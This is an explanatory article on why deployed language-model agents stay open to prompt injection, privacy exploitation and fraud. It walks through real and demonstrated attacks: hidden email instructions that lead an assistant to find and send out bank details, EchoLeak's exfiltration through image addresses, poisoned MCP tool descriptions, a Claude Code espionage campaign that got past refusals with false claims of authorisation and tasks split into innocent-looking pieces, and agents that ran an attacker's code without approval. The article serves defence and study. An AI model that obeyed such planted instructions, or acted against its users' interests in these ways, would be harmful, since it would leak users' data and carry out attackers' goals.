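# Prompt injection, privacy exploitation and fraud: why deployed language models remain vulnerable

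## How a deployed language model reads text and takes actions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, and then deploy them in chatbots, search engines, office software and programming tools. The first widely used chatbots could do little except reply to the person typing. Deployed models now read email, browse the web, search private files and operate other programs, and people have found ways to abuse these abilities. Outsiders plant instructions in text that a model will read. People use models to extract or infer private information about others. Criminals use models to break into computers and cheat people, and they also try to trick models that handle money or accounts for someone.

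Much of this vulnerability arises because a deployed model receives everything it reads as one continuous sequence, and because ordinary software carries out many of the requests the model writes.

### One sequence of text

Software first splits every message into tokens, such as words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes tokens as the atomic units of a model's input and output. Images and sound become tokens too. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a likely next one. The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

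The context window is all the text available to a model when it produces its next output. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. This distinction matters for privacy because a model may be able to give a person's address either from its training data or from a letter someone pasted into the conversation. The largest windows of Anthropic's Claude models hold a million tokens, enough for several long novels, and a single request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages.

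The developer's application fills the window, usually from several places. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's standing instructions, such as a shop's instruction to discuss only its own products. The application also adds descriptions of the available tools and, if the product has a memory, stored notes. Anthropic's coding assistant, for example, starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is smaller, of the notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. The user's message follows, often with retrieved documents, which are passages that a search program selected because they seem relevant to the request. The model keeps no record of the conversation, so the application resends the accumulated text each time it calls the model. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, the software drops part of it, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which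 parts the model can still see.

Labels separate these pieces. In OpenAI's format, the application gives every message a role that the model cannot change: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and "developer" for those of the company building on its models, although the usual name for the developer's standing instructions is the system prompt. The user role is also, in OpenAI's words, "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Anthropic's format returns the results of many tools to the model in a marked block inside a message with the user's role. A stranger's email can therefore sit inside a message labelled as the user's.

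OpenAI gives each role a rank. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Tool results, quoted passages and other untrusted content (text or images from someone other than the developer or the user) have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still describes this "chain of command" as the core of the specification. The ranking describes what training aims for. No separate program inside the model enforces it, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification. The role labels can only influence the model's behavior. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that language models do not inherently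 distinguish instructions from data.

### Tool calls and agents

A language model can only output tokens. It can write an email, but something else has to send it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to do something, and the developer's software (or in some cases Anthropic's) runs the operation.

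For example, a company's accounts office might use an email assistant whose developer has given it tools to read the inbox, search the company's shared files and send replies. When a user asks it to answer a supplier's question about a late payment, the application sends the model this request along with the system prompt and the list of tools. The model outputs a call to the inbox tool, with the supplier's name as the search term. The application runs the search, adds the supplier's emails to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then outputs a second call, to find the payment record in the shared files. The application returns the record in the same way, and the model outputs a third call, containing the reply to the supplier. Once the model outputs a message with no tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the result.

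This loop makes the assistant an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that the word has no settled definition, but offers a similar working description. Some agents browse the open web or write and run code, and some divide a job among sub-agents that pass text to one another. The software that manages an agent's tools, memory and sequence of steps is called a harness. How much a person sees while the agent works depends on the harness. With tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, a model can search, read the results and search again several times before the developer's application receives anything.

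Every tool result adds text to the context window, and that text can affect the next tool call. The calls have consequences outside the conversation, some of them irreversible; OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. Even fetching a web page can do harm, because the request sends whoever runs the site the full address, including any of a user's personal details in it.

### Who acts against whom

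Sorting the abuses requires distinguishing four parties. The developer trains the model or builds a product on it. The Frontier Model Forum separates these jobs and calls the company that serves an agent to users the deployer, though one company often does both. The user gives the model its tasks. A third party is anyone else whose text reaches the model or who is affected by its actions, such as the supplier who wrote to the accounts office. The fourth party is the person whom data describe, who may have no dealings with the model, such as an employee whose salary is in the shared files or a stranger whose name appears in the training data.

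*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it intends for its models, divides this list into two groups. Developers and users are "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to. Third parties have interests that the model should consider, but no right to direct it. Most of the abuses below cross a boundary of this kind, though the party crossing it varies.

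| Abuse | Who acts | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user who wants help that the model was trained to refuse | The developer's safety rules, and anyone the help would harm |
| Direct prompt injection | A user whose input makes the model disregard the developer's instructions | The developer |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who plants instructions in untrusted content | The user |
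| Privacy exploitation | A user or a third party who extracts or infers personal information | The person whom the data describe |
| Fraud | A criminal, either using a model or dealing with someone else's agent | The person deceived, or the agent's user |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, and usage varies. The Frontier Model Forum counts as direct injection any malicious user input that overrides system instructions and guardrails, which includes many jailbreaks. The distinction is still useful, as an example in OpenAI's specification shows. A customer tries to get a car dealer's sales assistant to sell a car for one dollar. Quoting a low price is not dangerous and no safety training forbids it, but the customer is working against the dealer's instructions and financial interests. Someone who presses the same assistant for help building malicious software, which has nothing to do with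 the dealer's business, is attempting a jailbreak.

Fraud against an agent can resemble indirect injection, since in both cases a third party sends text that makes the agent do the wrong thing. In an injection, the attacker tries to replace the user's task with their own, while a fraudster may leave the task alone and lie about the facts. If the accounts assistant is preparing payments and receives a convincing false invoice, it can follow its user's instructions exactly and still lose the money.

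### Where each abuse could enter the email assistant

The inbox is the most exposed point, because anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the standard case, in which an email from an unknown sender carries hidden instructions that lead the agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The user need not open or notice the email, because asking the agent to summarise new messages is enough to bring it into the context window. Such injections have also been found outside the laboratory. Microsoft issued a public vulnerability notice for an email-based prompt injection in 2025, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

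Planted text can also arrive through the shared files, if a third party has contributed a document, or through the user's own message. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article without reading to the end, where there is an instruction to search the user's mail for identity numbers and forward them. Because the user pasted it, the instruction arrives under the user's role. OpenAI says the model should do the harmless part of the task and ask whether the user meant the rest.

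Malicious text can also come from a tool. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and return malicious text directly into the model's context. Memory makes any of these intrusions last longer. If an email leads the assistant to store a false note, for example that an outside address belongs to the finance director, the note returns in later sessions after the email is gone.

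Jailbreaks and direct injection come from the user. An employee might try to get the assistant to write a deceptive message that it was trained to refuse, or to send files outside the company when the system prompt forbids it. Privacy exploitation can also come from the user, and it doesn't require a trick. The employee can ask for everything that the mail and files contain about a colleague, and the assistant has permission to run each search. Privacy exploitation can also start outside the company, when a correspondent asks a friendly question and the assistant's reply contains more than that correspondent should know. The model can reveal some personal information without using any tool, because it retained that information from training.

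A criminal can use an assistant with a sending tool to write to victims and keep up the correspondence. A criminal can also target a company that uses such an assistant by sending its accounts office a false change of bank details and waiting for the assistant to act on it.

### Threat models, success rates and system cards

The accounts assistant's safety depends on who might attack it. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can reach and knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks along these lines. According to the OECD's summary, attackers aim to violate a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of the information it holds.

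*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with a fully specified threat model. Contestants sent emails to a simulated email assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not asked for. They controlled only the subject and body of each email. They knew how the defences worked and how the assistant retrieved mail, but they did not know the system prompt or the exact names of the tools, and they could not see the model's output. They did learn which stages each attempt had passed, and there was no penalty for failure. The lack of a penalty favours attackers, but a real attacker who can send email for free is in a similar position.

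The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker gets it within a stated number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In the contest, 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct emails. About 29,000 of the emails (14%) triggered the sending tool correctly, but only about 3,000 (1.4%) also evaded the defences, as a real attack would need to.

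An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. A defence that stops one email will probably stop near copies of it, and a human attacker learns from failures. Still, when a scenario allows many attempts, the success rate per scenario can be far higher than the rate per attempt for the same system.

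Many of the published rates for leading models come from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Askell and Carlsmith name system cards as one place where Anthropic will disclose how Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. The developer has better access to the model than any outsider, but it also chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, so a rate from a system card should be reported with its threat model.

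Measured success rates for these abuses have fallen, but nobody has been able to show that the problem is gone. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically against prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it with attacks reused from their contest, it let through 32%. A low rate applies only to the attacks tested, and attacks can be worded in practically endless ways. According to The Record, the NCSC post's author predicted that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove and that organisations will have to manage through how they design and run their systems.

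## Hacking, privacy and fraud in safety tests of leading models

Many safety tests simulate a simpler kind of abuse, in which a user asks the model for something harmful, and leave out malicious emails and compromised tools. Testers write requests in several categories of harm, send them to a set of models and count the answers that break a written policy. Some testers send the requests plainly, and others wrap them in jailbreaks. Because there can be thousands of answers, a second language model, called the judge, usually grades them, and people check a sample.

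An average safety score can hide large differences between categories. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that hacking, privacy and fraud are among the weaker categories, though the evidence is better for privacy and hacking than for fraud.

### Results by category of harm

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software called Aymara AI turned ten written policies into 250 requests and marked each answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 requests whose answers the software had marked inconsistently, which left 4,520 answers. The mean safety score was 73.2%. A human rater who marked 226 answers without seeing the software's verdicts agreed with it on 93%.

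Scores varied more between categories than between models. The average was 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where even the best model scored 45.5%. Malicious use, which includes phishing, scams and fraud, had the second-highest average at 91.8%. Illegal activities, which groups hacking with drugs, weapons and terrorism, came fourth at 84.6%.

The low privacy score may partly reflect a disagreement about parody. The policy behind it forbids revealing personal information and also any content falsely attributed to a real person. One of the discarded requests was for fictional lawsuits involving a pop star, and Contreras concedes that developers may see the imitation of public figures as creative or satirical. The misinformation requests look easy by comparison. Sample questions include whether the Earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, and any accurate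 answer passes.

Because an answer can break a policy and still be useless to a criminal, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured usefulness separately in *SafeRBench*. They tested 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,128 harmful queries spread evenly over six categories and three levels of severity. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether the written reasoning identified the user's intent, how risky the answer was, and how practical it would be to carry out. On social and ethical questions, the models usually identified a harmful purpose and gave answers of little practical use. They often identified the purpose of cybersecurity and privacy questions too, but gave more usable answers to them than to any other category.

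This result is odd because, across the 19 models, those that recognised intent better tended to give much safer answers (a rank correlation of −0.95 with the answer's risk). Gao and colleagues blame a bias towards helpfulness, especially where the answer consists of code or technical instructions. However, they deliberately left ethics out of their usability score, so sound defensive advice, which is also practical, could presumably earn a high mark.

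Newer models are not obviously safer on fraud. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three leading models of December 2025. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, each in English and Hausa and in four time frames, for a total of 1,440 trials. Only 33.3% of the answers on financial crime, such as local fraud schemes and money laundering, were safe.

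That number has been cited as a finding about fraud, but the other categories were nearly as bad, at 33.3% for social engineering, 35.0% for violence and 42.1% for information operations such as electoral interference. The rewording also affected the results more than the subject did. Changing the time frame alone moved the safe share between 15.6% and 57.2%. The study is good evidence that these models were brittle, but it only weakly supports the claim that fraud was a particular weakness.

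*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It covers 12 mostly older models, from very small ones that run on a single graphics card to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 400 harmful requests from public test sets, 80 in each of five categories, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. With the templates, cybercrime and fraud requests both succeeded more often than misinformation and weapons-related requests in 10 of the 12 models. In the smallest model, cybercrime attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time and weapons-related ones 54.4%. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.2% and 8.1%.

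With 80 requests per category, the margin of error is up to 11 percentage points, so the gap in Gemini could easily be chance. The pattern in ten of the twelve models is harder to attribute to chance. But every model received the same requests, so if the fraud questions happened to be worded more mildly than the others, that would affect all twelve results.

The contrary evidence on fraud is fairly strong. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful questions in ten categories, rewrote each with six persuasion techniques, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested five open models, which anyone can download and run. In all four languages, fraud was among the three categories where attacks succeeded least often, and privacy was among the lowest four. Fraud attacks still succeeded between 48% and 65% of the time, and the rate for malware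 stayed high, between 61% and 73%.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of unsafe answers by category for 18 models, with and without jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, most models' rates were at or near zero in every category. With them, privacy attacks succeeded more often than misinformation attacks in 13 of the 18 models. The category that groups hacking and financial crime with weapons and terrorism had a higher rate than misinformation in only 10. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in the privacy category even under attack.

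Four of these studies allow a rough comparison. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the models in each study. The figures from Mondal and colleagues are also averaged over the four Indian languages.

| Study | Requests | Hacking | Privacy | Fraud | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Plain | 15.4 (with other crime) | 75.7 (with impersonation) | 8.2 (with other malicious use) | 4.3 |
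| Said and Sani | Reworded | – | – | 66.7 (financial crime) | 57.9 (information operations) |
| Mondal and colleagues | Persuasive | 69.4 (malware) | 63.1 | 57.8 | – |
| Tong and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 10.1 (hacking, fraud and other crime) | 13.5 | In the hacking figure | 8.3 |

The rows are not comparable with each other. Said and Sani got unsafe answers from Gemini 3 Pro in 73.3% of their trials, while Tong and colleagues, using five jailbreak methods on a preview version of the same model, got them in 3.5%. This twentyfold difference must come mainly from the requests used and how the answers were marked. Within each row, models did worse on privacy than on fraud wherever a study measured both, although Tong and colleagues mix fraud with other crimes. Models also did worse on hacking than on fraud in the two studies that separate them. Fraud ranges from one of the best categories to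 one of the worst, and its rank seems to depend on what the testers included in it.

### The newest models

Testing leading models with plain requests no longer reveals much. On OpenAI's standard test, the company reported that ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, scored a perfect 1 in every category except two concerning personal data, where it scored 0.996 and 0.988. OpenAI later moved to Production Benchmarks, made from difficult conversations with real users, because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", according to the GPT-5.6 system card.

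The largest reported improvement is in hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only jailbreaks that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also states that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to commit fraud while working as an agent.

Such progress can reverse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the next models in the series. OpenAI found that the models became less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and it adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. The card also places both models at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, one step above "High". The same failure rate on hacking requests therefore matters more than it did a year earlier, because the models give better help when they fail to refuse.

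Outside testers provide a check on the developers' figures. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases on 17 private benchmarks. Its main misuse measures concern weapons. A single jailbreak attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance with biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are 5.7% and 6.2%. The tracker's nine risk areas include security and data protection, but fraud has no area of its own. Other public testing of the newest models also concentrates on the most catastrophic harms, and a low success rate for weapons requests doesn't show that requests for help with scams would fail as often.

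Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests, in which participants make authorised attacks on a system to find its faults. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on anonymised models, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to attack to 11.4% for the easiest. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

### Dual use and the case of hacking

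Hacking is the clearest example of dual use, in which a request serves lawful and harmful ends equally well. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems before criminals do. A tester looks for a server that lacks an update, checks whether an outsider can get in through it, and sees how far the access reaches. An intruder does the same things in much the same order. Either could send a model the same request for help, and a good answer would help both equally.

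A security tester, unlike an intruder, is authorised by an agreement with the system's owner that states which machines the test may touch and when. That agreement exists outside the conversation. The user can mention it or paste in a copy, but an intruder can make the same claim or forge the same document. The model has only the text in its context window to judge by, so reading it more carefully won't help much in telling the two apart.

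A model can usually judge a request for hate speech by its content, because an insulting paragraph about an ethnic group is harmful whoever asks for it. Requests involving privacy and fraud are harder to judge this way. Someone looking for a person's current address may be delivering court papers or stalking a former partner. An urgent email about an unpaid invoice may be routine office work or fraud, depending on whether the invoice is real.

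A model that refused every request that could help an intruder would also deny help to the people who repair systems. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it aims to make malicious use harder at scale while still allowing routine security work. A company with that aim will accept some answers that a strict safety test counts as failures. This probably explains part of the SafeRBench result, in which models recognised the signs of an attack but still gave useful answers.

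In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got the model to cooperate partly by falsely telling it that it was doing authorised defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few of the main decisions. The agent sometimes reported login details to its operators that did not work.

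Both methods exploited the model's lack of context. It could not check the claim about the security firm, and no single small task revealed the larger operation. A test that sends one openly harmful request at a time would miss this kind of abuse.

Developers have since tried to check authorisation outside the conversation. OpenAI handles accounts that it considers higher-risk more conservatively, and it has worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together, which is relevant when an attacker splits a task between them. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their most cyber-capable configurations from general sale and offer them to vetted defenders. Vetting provides evidence that the text of a request cannot, but it does not prevent misuse through a stolen account or by a dishonest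 employee, and attackers need no account to run an open model on their own computers.

### Why some categories do worse

Pal suggests that the gaps may exist because developers train their models on fewer examples of hacking and fraud than of weapons or misinformation. This fits Contreras's observation that the strongest categories are those that content moderators have policed for years. It also fits the jump from 59% to 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks, which OpenAI credits to new training techniques. But developers don't publish their safety training data in enough detail for outsiders to count the examples. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for Indian languages, where fraud was one of the better categories. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training two copies of a model with different amounts of material on fraud and comparing them.

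Another possibility is that requests in some categories are less obviously harmful. The ranking in *IndicSafeEval* supports this. The two most exposed categories were usually government decision-making and political lobbying or illegal activity, depending on the language, while hate speech was the least exposed in every language. Mondal and colleagues suggest that political requests are ambiguous and hate speech is easy to recognise. But Gao and colleagues balanced their queries for severity across the categories, and their models often recognised the intent behind requests about cybersecurity and privacy. Obscure wording can't explain why a model answers after identifying the purpose. Dual use is a better explanation, because recognising that a request could help an attacker doesn't establish that the person asking is one.

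The judges are also imperfect, and several of the studies measured by how much:

- Pal compared the judge with a human reviewer using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.91 for the safest models to 0.71 for the least safe, so the judge was least reliable where attacks succeeded most.
- Said and Sani used a Gemini model as judge. On a sample of 150 answers it rated Gemini 3 Pro safe 26% of the time, while GPT-4o gave it 18%. The two judges agreed exactly on Claude.
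- In the human check by Mondal and colleagues, the judge counted 73% of sampled attacks as successful and the human annotators 67%.

Errors of six to eight points are nearly as large as the gap between financial crime and information operations in Said and Sani's results, so that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. They are far too small to explain the 34 points between cybercrime and weapons in Pal's smallest model, or the 71 points between misinformation and privacy in the 20-model study. A judge could produce gaps that large only by making many more mistakes in one category than in another. The comparisons above are by model, by language or overall, not by category, so they don't rule this out.

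The way the requests were categorised may also explain some of the apparent weakness on fraud. One of the two test sets that Pal used has no separate category for fraud, and Pal sorted requests by keyword where labels were missing. Requests from one set also went into a different collection of jailbreak templates from the rest. If most of the fraud requests came from the set with the stronger templates, the templates account for some of the apparent weakness. A cleaner comparison would use the same templates for every category, match the requests for severity as Gao and colleagues did, and have people mark a sample from each category separately.

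## How prompt injection works

In the tests above, the user asked for something harmful. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and may have asked only for a summary of their email. A third party makes the harmful request by leaving it somewhere the agent will read it.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In the first examples, which were direct, people typed instructions into small applications built on GPT-3 and got them to abandon the developer's task. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They also discussed attacks that steal data, persist between sessions and spread from one system to the next. Security researchers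 have since shown all of these in commercial products.

### From planted text to tool call

An attacker who wants bank details from the accounts office in the first section could send an email that looks like a routine enquiry but includes a passage addressed to the office's email assistant, perhaps in white text on a white background so that no person will notice it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that such an attack can work even if the attacker doesn't know when the agent will open the email or what the user will ask it to do.

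A few hours later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the new messages. The application copies their text into the context window, as it is designed to. Converting an email to plain text often discards colours and font sizes, so the hidden passage can reach the model looking like any other sentence.

The model then predicts what comes next. Often the result is an ordinary summary, because developers train models not to act on such passages. But if the passage resembles a legitimate request closely enough, the most likely continuation may be a tool call that carries it out, such as a search of the shared files for bank details. A second call sends the details to an outside address. The application runs both calls because the assistant has the employee's permissions, which allow searching and sending. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into a server. According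 to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a defining feature of attacks on agents is that the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent can read private information, takes in untrusted content and can send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) identifies it as the common cause of several recent attacks. The email assistant meets all three conditions, as does almost any assistant useful for office work. Deleting files or planting a false note in the agent's memory doesn't require the agent to send data out.

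Finally, the employee gets the model's summary. It may not mention the extra tool calls, either because the planted text included an instruction to hide them or because the model only answered the question. *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* (Allan, 2026) describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT, found by the security company Check Point. An attacker could hide an instruction in a shared conversation. When a user opened the conversation and sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered normally while also reading the user's connected Gmail account and passing information to the attacker. The only visible sign was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

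Users rarely see more than this by default. According to Zhang and colleagues, personal agents deliberately keep tool calls and intermediate reasoning out of the chat, and their developers treat leaks of this material into the conversation as bugs. Users can turn on a fuller record in some products, but an agent that runs all day produces more than anyone is likely to check.

### Commands and data

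SQL injection is a similar problem that can be completely fixed. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types in a search box into an SQL command, then sends the command to the database. A visitor who types SQL instead of a search term can therefore change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

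Parameterised queries fix this. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database parses the command before it receives the value, so it can't execute the visitor's text. If someone enters a command as a customer name, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works equally well against new ones.

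David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a National Cyber Security Centre post of December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries, which keep data separate from instructions. A model estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, or p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The developer's instructions, the user's question, a stranger's email and the role labels are all in x₁ to xₙ. The labels influence the prediction, but the model has no separate input whose contents it cannot treat as instructions.

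The post illustrates this with a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. The system prompts the model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements, then supplies the CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. If the recruiter stored the same CV in a database with a parameterised query, the database would treat the hidden text only as data.

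Models often behave as if they distinguish instructions from data, and many of them will score that CV on its merits. The claim that they make no distinction means that nothing enforces one. David C acknowledges that training a model to prioritise instructions and marking which text is data can both make attacks harder. But a parameterised query rules out a whole class of attacks, while training only makes a bad continuation less likely, by an amount that has to be measured.

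Unlike databases, agents also often have to follow instructions in the data they read. A database can safely refuse to treat a customer's surname as a command because a surname never needs to be one. But a user may ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on its web page, or to do whatever a manager's latest email requests. An agent that ignored every instruction in untrusted content could not do these jobs. It has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow, and that depends on the situation rather than on where the text came from.

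### The confused deputy

Because of this, David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a different old problem, the confused deputy. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described it in 1988, using an incident on a commercial computer that many customers shared. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills.

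The compiler used its own permission to access the billing file on behalf of that user, who had no such permission, because it didn't distinguish between the two. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can get to misuse its own. The accounts office's assistant fits this description because a stranger who can't read the shared files can write to the assistant, which can read them.

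Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy. The compiler could have opened the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own, and the computer would then have refused. This fix works only if the program can reliably tell who made the request. When a model writes a tool call, the call results from everything in the context window together, and the application can't tell from the call alone whether the employee's request or the stranger's email prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says a developer should assume an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

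An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it widely until the developers respond, because millions of users may have the same model. Criminals have also tricked office workers into sending money for decades, but employees differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may not work on the next. openmatter, in *Industry Updates*, reports an experiment by the AI Now Institute in which one injection worked unchanged on four models from two companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

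AI products can also contain the older, fixable kind of confused deputy. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* covers AgentForger, a flaw the security company Zenity Labs found in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. If an employee followed a manipulated link, it created a new agent under the employee's account. The agent inherited the employee's connections to other apps, skipped the usual approval steps and checked the attacker's inbox for instructions every five minutes. Zenity considers this a development of cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious link makes a browser send a request to a site where the user is already logged in. The standard defence is for the website to check that the request began on one of its own pages, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

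### Routes of entry

An attacker can use any channel that feeds text into the model's context window. Web pages are the most open, because anyone can publish one. A browser normally keeps websites apart, so a page in one tab can't read the user's mail in another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how a built-in assistant weakens this separation. The assistant can fetch pages, read files and look through the browsing history, and each of these tools can carry data between zones that the browser would otherwise isolate.

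At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs showed that it could take over the AI assistants in five browser products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck, the attack needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Programming tools that read the web are also exposed. The security company Intezer found that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, rewrite its own settings and start a tool server under the attacker's control, with the developer's privileges. Adversa AI lists the flaw, CVE-2026-10591, as fixed.

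Email lets an attacker target a chosen person. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the flaw in the Microsoft notice mentioned in the first section. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email, documents and chats. An outsider could send the worker an email containing hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search program might select that email, and the instructions could lead Copilot to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The worker's browser would then send the information to the attacker by requesting the image, without the worker clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim published the details in June 2025. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

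Fox News' *AI flaw leaked Gmail data before OpenAI patch* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, also since fixed, in which a normal-looking email contained instructions the user never saw. An attacker doesn't need email if a company's other records accept text from outside. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* summarises AgentFlayer, a set of attacks Zenity demonstrated in 2025. A manipulated support ticket made a programming tool reveal login keys, and altered customer records made Salesforce's assistant redirect customer contacts to the attacker's domain.

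Code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their work, are a natural route for prompt injection because programmers often download strangers' code and ask an agent to review it. In the AI Now experiment, researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both running in autonomous mode, to review a prepared folder. The agents ran the attacker's program on the user's computer without asking for approval. openmatter notes that this is a laboratory result and that nobody has seen the technique used in a real attack. The result is still awkward for developers because checking unfamiliar code for danger is one of the things people want these agents to do.

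Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for prompt injection. Whoever makes a tool also writes its description, which the application adds to the context window. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent use other companies' services. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that was supposed to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions that the model could read but the program did not normally show to the user. When a programmer's agent used the tool, the agent read private login keys from the programmer's computer and passed them to the tool along with the numbers.

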